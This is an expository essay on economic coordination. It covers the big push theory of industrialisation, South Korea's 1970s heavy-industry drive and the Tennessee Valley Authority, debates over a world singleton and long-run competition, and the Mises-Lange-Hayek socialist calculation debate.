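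In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, working in London on the future of eastern Europe, imagined 20,000 unemployed farm workers taking jobs in a new shoe factory. They would spend only a small part of their wages on shoes, so the factory would probably fail for lack of customers. But if a million workers took jobs across a range of industries making things that workers buy, they would be one another's customers, and all the factories might be profitable. Economists came to call this the *big push*. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted planners to treat the region's new industry as if it were one huge firm.

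Maurice Dobb, a Marxist economist at Cambridge who defended Soviet planning, made a related argument about timing. A steelworks takes years to build and lasts for decades, and its profits may depend on whether someone else is building a shipyard. The steelmaker cannot learn this from today's steel price, which reflects current demand. By the time prices reflect a surplus of steelworks or a shortage of shipyards, the owners have already spent the money. A planning board could decide on both in advance. Dobb was unimpressed by Lange's trial-and-error pricing because a board that used it would also discover its mistakes only after the money was spent.

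Dobb's argument is good, but it covers only the uncertainty that investors create for each other. A board that orders the steelworks and the shipyard together still doesn't know whether there will be demand for ships.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, turned Rosenstein-Rodan's story into a model and found that it needs an extra assumption. If factories enlarge each other's markets only through the profits their owners spend, a lone factory that loses money shrinks everyone else's market, and the next factory does even worse. Building many factories together would therefore lose money too. For a big push to work, a factory has to enlarge other firms' markets even while it is losing money, which it can do by paying higher wages than people earned before.

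In a simple example, a country has 100 workers for every product it makes. In cottage production, each worker makes one unit and sells it for 1. A factory needs 20 workers just to get started, after which each further worker makes two units, but it has to pay all its workers 1.5 because factory work is unpleasant. It cannot charge more than 1, because cottage producers would undercut it. If the country had only one factory, that factory would sell 100 units, employ 20 + 50 = 70 workers and pay them 105, so it would lose 5. If every product had its own factory, the 100 workers per product would make 160 units and earn 150, leaving a profit of 10.

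| | No other industry builds | All other industries build |
|---|---|---|
| This firm builds a factory | −5 | 10 |
| This firm does not build | 0 | 0 |

The country can stay indefinitely with no factories or with factories everywhere, because nobody gains by building the first one or by closing one when they are everywhere. A lone factory would lose money, but its 70 workers would together earn 35 more than they did in the cottages, so it would still add 30 to the country's income after its loss. People would spend that income on other firms' products, a benefit the factory's owners have no reason to count.

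With these numbers, factories become profitable once more than half of all industries have them. If a push covered only 40 per cent of industries, every new factory would lose 1.25. A planner whose push covered too few industries could therefore do worse than one who did nothing.

Murphy and colleagues describe two other ways the same trap can arise, one of which concerns time. A factory that costs money now and produces cheaply later shifts income into the years when other new factories will be selling. They quote the historian John Sawyer on nineteenth-century American businessmen, who built far ahead of demand out of sheer optimism and found customers, without a planner, because so many others had done the same. They also warn that the outcome with more investment can be worse if building uses labour when it would be more valuable elsewhere.

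The other concerns shared infrastructure. A railway costs nearly the same however many firms use it, so each new user lowers the cost for the rest. If manufacturers wait for the railway while its investors wait for manufacturers, the country gets neither. Subsidising the railway may not be enough, because without factories to serve, it isn't worth what it cost to build. In Colombia in the 1880s, a coffee boom provided the traffic that railways needed.

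An obvious objection is that a shoe factory that can export freely does not need local customers. Murphy and colleagues reply with figures from the 1950s to the early 1970s. In fast-growing countries with more than 20 million people, rising demand at home accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the growth in industrial output. Even in South Korea, famous for its exports, the share was 53 per cent between 1955 and 1973. These figures show where the goods were sold, but not whether firms could have sold more of them abroad. The objection is weaker against the railway version of the argument, because exporters also have to get their goods to a port.

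### South Korea's heavy industry drive

In January 1973 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, who had seized dictatorial powers a few months earlier, announced a drive to build up heavy and chemical industry. His government chose six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It steered loans to them at rates about 5 percentage points below normal, cut their taxes and exempted them from much of the duty on imported inputs. Foreign lenders had turned down earlier schemes of this kind, and in 1969 the World Bank had concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979, and the next government dismantled the programme.

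Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, used the start and end of the drive to measure its effects. He compared the targeted manufacturing industries with the others, year by year, from 1967 to 1986. Output in the two groups had moved in parallel before 1973, so it is reasonable to think that it would have continued to do so without the drive. Afterwards, on his preferred estimate, output in the targeted industries grew 128 per cent relative to the rest. Coarser data that start earlier give an estimate of about 77 per cent. Output per worker in the targeted industries rose by 17 per cent and prices fell by about 10 per cent, both relative to the other industries.

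Almost any industry will grow if a government gives it cheap loans, so the growth up to 1979 proves little. The years after the loans ended are more informative. The gap in output persisted, and much of the improvement in exports came only in the 1980s. The other industries did not shrink as the favoured ones grew, and Lane found no sign that the drive had deprived them of investment. Earlier studies of Korea and Japan, which relied on simple correlations, had been much less favourable to industrial policy.

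It is less clear that this was a big push in Rosenstein-Rodan's sense. Industries that bought steel and other targeted goods grew faster, but those that supplied the targeted sectors gained little. This suggests the drive helped other firms more by giving them cheaper materials than by bringing them new customers. Lane also leaves out what the drive cost and how it affected the economy as a whole. His results are strong evidence that the policy changed what Korea was good at making, but they cannot show whether the same money would have done more elsewhere.

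Much of the urgency behind Park's policy came from competition with another state, North Korea. In 1969 President Nixon had told America's Asian allies to expect less military help, and Park wanted the beginnings of an arms industry before any attack by the North. At home, he faced no real electoral threat, and the industries he favoured had not lobbied for the policy.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

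An elected government made a similar attempt in one of the poorest parts of the United States. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, and over the next 25 years it built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal in a region of 163 counties. Federal spending up to 2000 totaled about $20 billion in 2000 dollars, nearly three-quarters of it between 1940 and 1958. The subsidy per household peaked in the early 1950s at about a tenth of average household income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to fund itself.

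Congress also considered setting up similar authorities in other regions but never did. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the valley's counties with those of six proposed authorities, the rest of the South and the rest of the country, adjusting for differences that existed before the programme began. Between 1940 and 1960, manufacturing employment grew 9.7 percentage points a decade faster in the valley than in the proposed authorities, and farm employment grew 11.9 points faster. Farming lost these gains after the subsidies ended, but manufacturing employment kept growing about 3 points a decade faster for another forty years.

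Whether the country as a whole gained is harder to measure, because there is no United States without the Authority to compare it with. Kline and Moretti used a model of how workers and capital move between counties, and put the programme's benefits at $23.8 billion against costs of $17.3 billion. The entire surplus came from the direct effect of the dams, roads and canal, which raised national manufacturing productivity by 0.3 per cent. Factories in the valley also became more productive by clustering together, the kind of self-sustaining growth that advocates of a big push hope for. But the estimates imply that a given percentage increase in the density of manufacturing jobs raises productivity by the same percentage everywhere. Other places therefore lost as much from jobs moving to the valley as the valley gained.

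This result undermines the case for using a big push to move industry between regions of a country. It has less bearing on a poor country with a closed market, since the valley's factories sold to the whole nation and did not depend on local shoppers.

Politicians kept the money flowing through six presidential elections and a change of party in the White House, which counts against the view that elected governments cannot sustain a long programme. War helped, because the dams became a national priority as a source of power for aluminium. But politicians failed to repeat the programme elsewhere. A 1937 bill for seven more authorities failed because of quarrels within Roosevelt's administration and opposition from power companies, and ten further bills before Congress in 1945 also failed. An unchallenged planner could have set up all of these authorities, but that might have been a mistake,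 since Kline and Moretti caution that the programme's return probably depended on conditions peculiar to the time and place.

### Coordination without a single planner

In the classic big push, as Morck (2011) describes it in *Finance and Governance in Developing Economies*, state planners coordinate the investments. The payoff table doesn't require the coordinator to be the state. A company that owned enough of the factories would also take account of the customers they bring each other. Large business groups sometimes do this. When the 1970s oil crisis left Hyundai's new shipyard with tankers that their buyers would not accept, the group founded a shipping line to operate them.

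Banks can also coordinate these investments. Marco Da Rin and Thomas Hellmann (2002), in *Banks as Catalysts for Industrialization*, added banks to a big-push model and found that a bank can set off industrialisation if it is large enough to finance a critical mass of firms and has enough market power to profit from doing so. But a bank with that much power can overcharge its borrowers.

A contract may solve even the isolation paradox. Suppose the 100 savers are offered a contract that binds them only if all 100 sign. Signing cannot hurt anyone, and a person who refuses gains nothing, because his refusal cancels the contract for everyone. But one stubborn or confused person is enough to block it. If the contract instead takes effect at sixty signatures, each signer gains 0.20 while each of the forty outsiders gains 1.20, so everyone has a reason to hold off signing and hope that sixty others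 sign. Unanimity might be possible among a dozen farmers behind a dike, but not in a country of millions.

Countries use taxes instead. Suppose a government pays 0.99 to everyone who saves a unit and raises the money by an equal tax on all 100 people. Saving now costs a person 0.01 and brings him 0.02, so everybody saves and each ends up 1 better off, as if saving were compulsory. This requires an authority that can make people pay, but voters can still be able to remove it.

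A government promise might be enough to get the factories built. If the government promises to cover any builder's loss and pay 1 on top, each firm gains by building, whatever the others do. When they all build, there are no losses to cover and the promise costs nothing. Murphy and colleagues think that encouragement alone could work in some cases, and that subsidies could too if the government spread them over enough industries. But a guarantee gives firms less reason to avoid losses. Investors would also have to believe it, which brings back the problem of time inconsistency.

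Like a single planner, governments that use subsidies have to know which investments belong together. Murphy and colleagues take the idea of "local knowledge" from Hayek and regard such knowledge as perhaps the main advantage private entrepreneurs have over governments. They consider infrastructure a good candidate for state support partly because roads and power stations are fairly standard projects, for which local knowledge matters less than in other activities. The Tennessee results fit this view, since the dams and roads accounted for all of the net gain.

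Korea's planners could also get round the problem by learning from other countries. According to Lane, they studied countries that had already industrialised, above all Japan, and borrowed parts of Japan's long-range plan for 1958 to 1968. They could see from Japan's example that shipyards need steel plate and machine tools, so they did not have to work this out for themselves. A government that wants to promote the industries of 2070 has no such example to follow.

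## Competition over centuries and the case for a single world authority

A government can tax citizens who would otherwise leave saving for the future to their neighbours, but no higher authority can do the same to governments. Even far-sighted states may stay in a contest that leaves them all worse off, because a state that drops out alone falls behind. Some writers on humanity's long-term future conclude that the world needs a single authority above its states. Others think that, given enough time, those who care most about the future will outcompete everyone else and control it.

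### Bostrom's singleton

A world order is a singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, only if the agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of it.

A world dictatorship could meet this definition, and so could a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, though it might do little more than keep the peace and otherwise go unnoticed. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if it tells people to favour others who follow it and has so many followers that people no longer benefit from rejecting it. A democratic world republic qualifies too, although its voters could overrule it. The argument for a singleton is therefore an argument against rival states,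 and it does not support Lee's or Bell's doubts about elections.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve four problems that may be unsolvable while there are many independent powers at the highest level. The most familiar is the arms race. If two equal rivals both raise military spending from 1 to 5 per cent of national income, neither is any safer, and each gives up another 4 per cent of its income every year even if they never fight. The second is the wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson modelled. The third is extreme inequality, because one state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to take most of the world's wealth. Finally, whatever expands or reproduces fastest tends to become common over many generations, whether or not anyone values it, though a singleton could change which traits give an advantage.

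The danger of an arms race is a better reason for a world authority than inequality is. Rivals can limit an arms race by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed to restrict their defences against ballistic missiles. But no authority could make the United States stay in that treaty, and it withdrew in 2002. Thirty years is a short time for a danger that may last for centuries. The argument from inequality is weaker because the group that won the technological lead might itself become the singleton. Bostrom answers that an authority set up beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly, but this is true only if the world sets one up in time.

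Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and points to the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and international bodies. The recent record is less clear, since the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. He also concedes that a singleton might bring costly layers of bureaucracy, that trying to impose one by force could start a war, and that if a singleton went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it.

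### Hanson's race to the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to colonise space, to help explain why astronomers see no trace of alien civilisations. Settlers travel between "oases", such as stars with useful matter around them. Each ship, which Hanson calls a seed, founds a colony at an oasis. The colony grows on the local resources and then spends them on new seeds. The leading ships already travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, and whoever lands first gets it.

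Each colony decides how long to grow before it launches seeds, how fast and how far they will fly, and how well to protect them against dust and radiation. The number of daughter colonies it can expect is the number of seeds it has the resources to build, multiplied by the fraction that survive the flight. For example, a colony with the resources for 1,000 seeds would found ten new colonies if one seed in 100 survives at moderate speed, but only one if one in 1,000 survives at high speed (ignoring the extra resources a faster ship needs).

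Settlers who choose ten colonies over one cannot keep the frontier, even though ten looks better. Some of their descendants will trade part of the surplus for speed by launching sooner or flying faster. As long as each of their colonies leaves at least one surviving successor, the faster line continues and pulls ahead of the others. Some of its own descendants then overtake it in the same way. This stops only when nobody can go faster without dying out, at which point each colony leaves one successor on average. In the example, 999 of the 1,000 seeds perish, and the resources used for them are lost.

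This outcome can happen even if no settler wants it. People who would rather stay and build a civilisation can do so, but others will reach the next oasis first.

The pressure is weaker behind the front. Each generation there stays longer at its oasis and cares less about being near the leading edge. But these settlers all descend from frontier settlers, and will keep chasing the front if they have inherited the same tastes. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Settlers would use up whatever supports quick growth, but might leave most starlight and most of the matter in stars, which take too long to exploit. The loss could be much smaller than his title suggests.

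Much then depends on later settlers. Hanson says his most serious omission may be slower waves of settlers with different tastes, who could use what the first wave left behind. If a second wave set out from the same place at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would at any moment have reached about half the volume the first had, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. People who wanted to live in the galaxy might still be able to settle much of it, though without its richest resources.

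The model also applies only over many generations, because fast lineages take time to arise and outrun the rest. Settlers who crossed our galaxy in hops of ten light years would go through about 10,000 generations of colonies. *Space races*, a study of how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that settlement by very long flights would involve few generations, so competition among the settlers might lead to different strategies. The intentions of whoever launched the first ships would then matter more.

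Hanson assumes that colonies have different aims and that nobody coordinates them. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that the mix of plunderers and careful settlers will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". A singleton could coordinate them, but only if it acted early. The speed of light prevents settlers from enforcing claims ahead of them, and it would also prevent a government on Earth from catching a ship that ignored its rules. The government would have to control every launch from the start or send reliable enforcers with the ships. Under Bostrom's definition, an authority that colonists could escape would not count as a singleton, so calling an authority a singleton assumes that it has already solved this problem.

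### Futures that nobody chose

Competition might also determine important outcomes outside space. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Not all competition leads to one, since a society that deliberately sets up markets and elections has chosen to have them.

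Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Even a small advantage can have this effect. A group that grows half a percentage point a year faster than its neighbours will go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 1,800 years, though hardly anyone would notice the change within a lifetime. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. He presents this account as a plausible reading of the evidence, and it does not require every group of farmers to have spread by force.

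Competition seems gentler today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi regards as an economic handicap, yet no rival has overrun them because of it. He gives two reasons to think this may not last. People now live far above subsistence and can afford inefficient choices, but that surplus will disappear if populations keep growing after wealth stops growing. Technology also now changes too fast for competition to weed out ill-adapted institutions before conditions change again, but it could do so if invention slowed down. Both reasons depend on a long stagnation, which may be centuries away or may never come.

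Assadi thinks that any of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices. The second is enough coordination among independent states for them to give up such practices together, which requires each to trust the others' promises. The third is a strong advantage for defence over attack, so that a community can ignore its rivals and live as it likes. For example, foragers who could have held their land against any number of farmers would not have needed a treaty or a world government. However, a strong defence would also protect a cruel government from its neighbours.

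Someone who is very confident that humanity will choose its future must therefore be very confident that at least one of these conditions will hold. Suppose you give world government a 30 per cent chance, strong coordination a 30 per cent chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 30 per cent chance if there is neither. The chance that none of them holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. To lower it to 5 per cent, you would have to raise each chance to about 63 per cent. Assadi does not defend particular numbers. The 34 per cent is a minimum probability for an evolutionary future only if such a future is inevitable when none of the conditions holds, which he suspects but does not prove.

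Even a world government would have to keep to its choice as its leaders died and their successors changed their minds. Olson saw this problem in every autocracy. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could preserve a set of aims indefinitely because they need not age, or that people who lived much longer could stay in office. Either approach would preserve bad choices as well as good ones.

He also admits that coordination is not enough. To choose its future, humanity would need to know a great deal about the long-run consequences of its actions, and he considers it "very much open to doubt" whether anyone can. His own example shows how serious this problem is. A world council of foragers would have had good reason to ban farming, because it harmed the health of the first farmers. The ban would also have prevented cities, writing and modern medicine, but no forager could have weighed those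 losses against the harm to health.

### Whether competition favours the patient

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a much more hopeful view of competition. People who care about the distant future save more and put more effort into children or institutions that will carry on their values, while others use up what they have. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year and the other spends 3 per cent. After 200 years the thriftier family is about 59 times as rich. On this view, the far-sighted will gradually replace the short-sighted, so they don't need a single authority to protect them.

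Christiano's argument also challenges Hanson's. A settler who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people has as much reason to expand quickly as one who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and he can postpone the happiness until his territory is secure. Competition would then favour neither aim. Christiano accepts that this has not been true historically, because people die and their children and successors want different things. He expects the argument to apply better once people can build organisations or machines that pass on their aims accurately.

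The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a related result about markets, with an added condition. In their model, traders live for ever and can bet on anything that might happen. Each trader has a *discount factor*, the weight he gives to consumption next year relative to this year, so a trader at 0.99 is more patient than one at 0.97. Each also has a *belief error*, which measures how far his probabilities are from the true ones. It is calculated by multiplying the true probability of each outcome by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the trader's, then adding up the results. The error is zero only if all his probabilities are correct.

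In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) define a trader's survival index as the logarithm of his discount factor minus his belief error. They show that any trader whose index is below another trader's eventually vanishes, meaning his consumption shrinks towards zero. The table applies this to traders who bet once a year on a fair coin.

| Trader | Discount factor | Chance he gives to heads | Belief error | Survival index |
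|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, badly mistaken | 0.99 | 38% | 0.030 | −0.040 |
| Less patient, accurate | 0.97 | 50% | 0 | −0.030 |
| Patient, slightly mistaken | 0.99 | 45% | 0.005 | −0.015 |

If only the first two trade with each other, the less patient one survives. The patient trader saves more, but he loses more on bad bets than he gains from the extra saving. Against the same accurate rival, his patience would make up for a belief error of up to about 0.020, so he would survive if he put the chance of heads between 40 and 60 per cent.

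The third trader beats them both. As his share of the wealth approaches 100 per cent, market prices come to reflect his belief that heads has a 45 per cent chance. Competition has then selected a patient trader whose forecasts are wrong, and his error persists in market prices.

Selection of this kind is also slow. In the version of the model where each trader consumes a fixed share of his wealth, suppose the first two traders start equally rich. The accurate trader then has only about a 62 per cent chance of being ahead after a century of annual bets, and about an 88 per cent chance after a thousand years. Luck with the coin outweighs judgement for many generations, so the theorem gives little reason to rely on such selection when choosing institutions for the next fifty years.

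It also requires *complete markets*, in which people can trade every risk. Another of their papers, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), shows that without complete markets the result may fail, and that a trader's survival can then depend on his tastes as well as his patience and beliefs. A later review, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), adds that the result can also fail when consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated. Markets for the distant future are far from complete. A Londoner today cannot trade with people not yet born to insure against a flood in 2150, and a trader who correctly predicts that flood will die before he can profit from it.

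The model also leaves out pollution and theft. Traders affect one another only through prices, and each securely owns what he starts with. But a factory owner can save patiently and bet wisely while he poisons the river for everyone downstream, and a patient saver who cannot defend his savings may lose them to an impatient neighbour with an army. The result is therefore weak evidence about competition between states, where no higher authority protects anybody's property, and even weaker evidence about Hanson's frontier, where nobody owns an oasis until he lands on it.

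### Patient rivals with other aims

Patience is compatible with almost any aim. Hanson's settlers have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave of colonisation, and they care less about anything that falls behind it. If competition selects for patience, it may select for people like them, who plan very far ahead while using up shared resources.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, makes a similar objection to Christiano with a simple model of how values spread. Initially, 1 per cent of the population cares about the long term and has values like Christiano's, 0.2 per cent are fanatics who also care about the long term, and everyone else thinks short-term. The first group spreads at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and the rest at 1. The first group grows to just over a fifth of the population, but by then the fanatics make up about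 half. By the twentieth step, the first group is back to roughly 1 per cent. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for ever. But it is no more plausible that people with Christiano's values would always spread faster than every kind of fanatic.

Caring about the future can also make people less willing to act. *Should we expect the future to be good?* argues that careful people hesitate before drastic steps because they know how little they can foresee and suspect that their own values may be mistaken. Someone with short-term aims may reshape an institution for his own benefit and affect the next century without meaning to. This argument is a good reply to the claim that influence must pass to those who want it most. Crawford concludes only that nobody has a principled way to estimate the probability that the future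 will be good, not that it will be bad.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, separates two problems that call for different remedies. In the first, such as an arms race or a wasteful dash for the galaxies, all the rivals would rather slow down, so they would all gain from an enforceable agreement. The second is that some rivals, whom Carlsmith calls "locusts", might value growth for its own sake. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which a settler who wanted to live there would not do, and it has no reason to sign a treaty against this. Christiano's altruist cannot copy the locust's strategy, because he would destroy what he wanted the galaxy for. Moral scruples, or the need to protect fragile human bodies, could be a handicap in the same way.

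Enforcing agreements among willing parties would not stop such rivals. An authority would have to prevent anyone from creating them, or at least keep them from growing strong, which might mean deciding who may settle new territory, reproduce or build weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require much of this control, but he finds the prospect frightening because the same powers could serve a tyranny or end discovery.

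The need for control would be smaller if settlers could easily defend what they held, which is Assadi's condition of strong defence. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, one reader guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent, but agreed that the world would need serious safeguards if space combat did not favour the defender. A judgement about the need for central control can therefore depend heavily on a military question that nobody can yet answer.

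The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that fierce competition leaves nothing except growth. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), he points out that plankton compete intensely for light in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many species survive. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it. He also argues that human kindness and anger at cheats arose from competition, because people who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone.

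Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only among parties that have roughly equal power, can gain from dealing with each other, and remember who cheated them before. Neighbouring states that trade often meet these conditions. Foragers facing a much larger farming population did not, and settlers racing outwards at a large fraction of the speed of light would seldom deal with the same colony twice. A singleton would also remove the balance of power, unless it was a republic that kept power divided among its citizens.

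## Hayek's argument that no single mind can hold the knowledge

The arguments for a single planner mostly depend on the planner knowing enough to plan well. Olson's ruler knows that a dike will raise national income by 36, and the planner behind a big push knows which factories will become one another's customers. Hayek objected that nobody can know enough to run a whole economy, however secure he is or however much he cares about the future. His argument grew out of the calculation debate.

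### Mises and the missing prices

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a country where the state owns all the means of production, such as mines, machines and factories. People still receive consumer goods and can swap them. If smokers trade one cigar for five cigarettes, officials can see how people value the two. But the state owns every blast furnace, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no price.

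Mises's main example is a railway. Suppose a direct line through the hills would take 10,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, while a line round them would take 14,000 tonnes and 1.5 million hours. If steel costs £500 a tonne and labour £10 an hour, the direct line costs £25 million and the longer one £22 million. If steel costs £2,000 a tonne, the direct line is cheaper, at £40 million against £43 million. Engineers can work out the quantities, but the right choice depends on how badly other people need the steel and the labour, and prices reflect that. Mises wrote that without prices the state could still choose a route by edict, but only from "vague estimates".

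Some Marxists proposed counting everything in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make. One needs eight hours of work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract, and the other needs nine hours and one unit. Labour accounting treats them as equally costly, even though the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. He added that an hour of skilled work is not worth the same as an hour of simple work. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), who defend labour accounting, reply in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* that these defects make it approximate rather than useless. Mises admitted that market prices also have serious defects but still thought them good enough for practical purposes, so he applied a stricter test to labour accounting.

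Mises accepted that some planners could manage without prices. A farmer living alone can choose between more pasture and more hunting because he can follow each process from start to finish. An economy in which nothing changed could keep repeating what had worked. But he thought prices were indispensable when production passed through many long stages, as in a choice between using a river to generate electricity and extending a coal mine.

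### Lange's planning board

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) answered that a planning board could supply the missing prices itself. Under his scheme, as Cottrell and Cockshott describe it, the board announces a price for every means of production. Managers must treat these prices as given, use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. Consumers and workers make their own choices. The board raises a price when managers ask for more than producers offer and lowers it when they ask for less.

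Suppose the board starts by pricing steel at 100 a tonne.

| Round | Board's price | Tonnes managers request | Tonnes mills offer | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,200 | 900 | Raises the price |
| 2 | 110 | 1,100 | 1,000 | Raises the price |
| 3 | 115 | 1,050 | 1,050 | Leaves it alone |
| 4 (an iron mine floods) | 115 | 1,050 | 850 | Raises the price |
| 5 | 120 | 1,000 | 900 | Raises the price |
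| 6 | 125 | 950 | 950 | Leaves it alone |

The board only has to notice shortages and surpluses. It doesn't need to know about the flood or why managers want steel. Lange had found a way to use scattered knowledge without collecting it, and for decades after the Second World War economists generally thought he had won the debate. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, Don Lavoie and others revised this history in the 1980s. They argued that Lange had shown how a board could find the right prices for one set of circumstances, while Mises and Hayek had been asking how it would keep up when circumstances changed.

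Hayek (1940), in *Socialist Calculation*, conceded that trial and error could work if conditions stayed roughly constant. In the table, however, the board takes two rounds to deal with one flooded mine. If it revises prices every three months, steel has the wrong price for half a year, and another mine may flood in the meantime. Hayek compared Lange's economy to an attacking army in which each man may move only on a special order and by the exact distance headquarters prescribes.

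While the price is too low, managers want 200 tonnes more steel than the mills can offer. In a market, the steel goes to whoever will pay most. Lange's board would need another rule for deciding who goes without, and a factory that receives no steel can't deliver its own products, so the shortage spreads. Cottrell and Cockshott, though socialists, accept this objection, which they take from Lavoie.

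Hayek also pointed out that a board can adjust prices in this way only for standard goods. It could not have found the right price for the gates of the Thames Barrier by watching for a surplus, because they were made for that project alone. Buyers of such goods usually ask several firms to tender. Hayek noted that much of the output of heavy industry, which socialists would nationalise first, is made to order.

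Lange promised to reply that autumn but did not do so until 1967, according to Kowalik (1987) in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*. By then he thought a computer could solve the equations directly. In 1945 he had given up on a second edition of his book because his views had moved so far from it. Kowalik thinks the most likely reason for the long silence is that Lange was moving towards a mixed economy with real markets.

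### The argument of 1945

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek explained why adjustment from the centre would be slow and clumsy. His argument, put together from that essay and the exchange with Lange, has seven premises:

1. To use resources well, people need scientific knowledge and also knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place".
2. Knowledge of particular circumstances lies scattered among many people, each of whom has only a fragment.
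3. Circumstances keep changing, so people have to keep revising their plans.
4. A central authority cannot gather the fragments and act on them while they are still useful.
5. The people who know the circumstances should therefore make the decisions that depend on them.
6. To fit their decisions together, these people also need to know how scarce things have become elsewhere, and they can learn this from prices.
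7. Prices keep up with change only if people set them by trading with one another.

Hayek concludes that many people who plan separately and trade at competitive prices will make fuller use of a society's knowledge than a single authority that directs everything.

Shipping illustrates the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. A naval architect knows how to design a more efficient ship, which is useful in every port, while a shipping agent knows that a particular steamer is leaving half empty on Friday. Hayek thought such facts were as useful to society as better techniques, because filling space that would have sailed empty saves resources. He complained that people tend to look down on those who make money this way, as if everyone should already have known about the empty space.

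The agent still has to know what is worth shipping. Hayek's example is tin. When somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, the price goes up. A manufacturer of tinned food doesn't need to know which happened. If he sees that tin costs 20 per cent more, he can use what he already knows about his own cans to decide whether to use thinner plate or switch to glass. Glassmakers then receive more orders and adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although hardly any of them know why. Hayek called this a "marvel" and compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials.

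Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could write down the equations needed to plan an economy, because no single person has all the facts that go into them. He granted that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. Economists had an older objection to planning, that nobody could do the calculations. Vilfredo Pareto counted 70,699 equations for an economy of just 100 people and 700 goods. Hayek quoted this figure in 1940, but his 1945 argument does not depend on it.

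That concession separates Hayek from some of his allies, who want a stronger conclusion. Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, insists that Mises proved a socialist economy literally impossible, and that this has nothing to do with whether planners lack decentralised knowledge. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, also wants a proof that planning is impossible in principle, and worries that Hayek left room for a technical solution by admitting that one was logically conceivable. Hayek's comparative claim is easier to defend than either, but it could turn out to be false, because it depends mainly on the premise that a central authority cannot gather the knowledge in time.

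### Four reasons why a planner might lack the knowledge

People defend that premise with four different claims, which they often fail to distinguish. The simplest is that knowledge is dispersed. If a hundred warehouse managers each know only their own stock, nobody knows the total. Better reporting would solve this, since a board that received accurate reports from all hundred could add them up. Hayek replied that statistics lump together things that differ in quality and location. A report of 500 tonnes of steel plate, for example, doesn't help a shipyard if all of it is the wrong thickness. This is a good objection to the summary tables of the 1940s, but a weaker one to a register that lists every plate separately.

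Two difficulties would remain even with such a register. Reports would have to be honest as well as detailed, but a manager who expects the board to cut his request has a reason to ask for more steel than he needs. The board would also have to know what to ask. In one of Martinelli's examples, Sarah needs a car to get to work, and her uncle, the local mechanic, would give her a discount. Either of them could report this in a sentence, but no official would think to put the question on a form.

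The second claim is that some knowledge is *tacit*: people use it but cannot fully put it into words or figures. Hayek's 1945 examples, such as the half-empty ship, are mostly facts that somebody could easily report. He made the stronger point in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, where he described skills that nobody could "recite in detail or report to a government agency". An experienced welder, for instance, may sense that a joint is weak without being able to explain how she knows.

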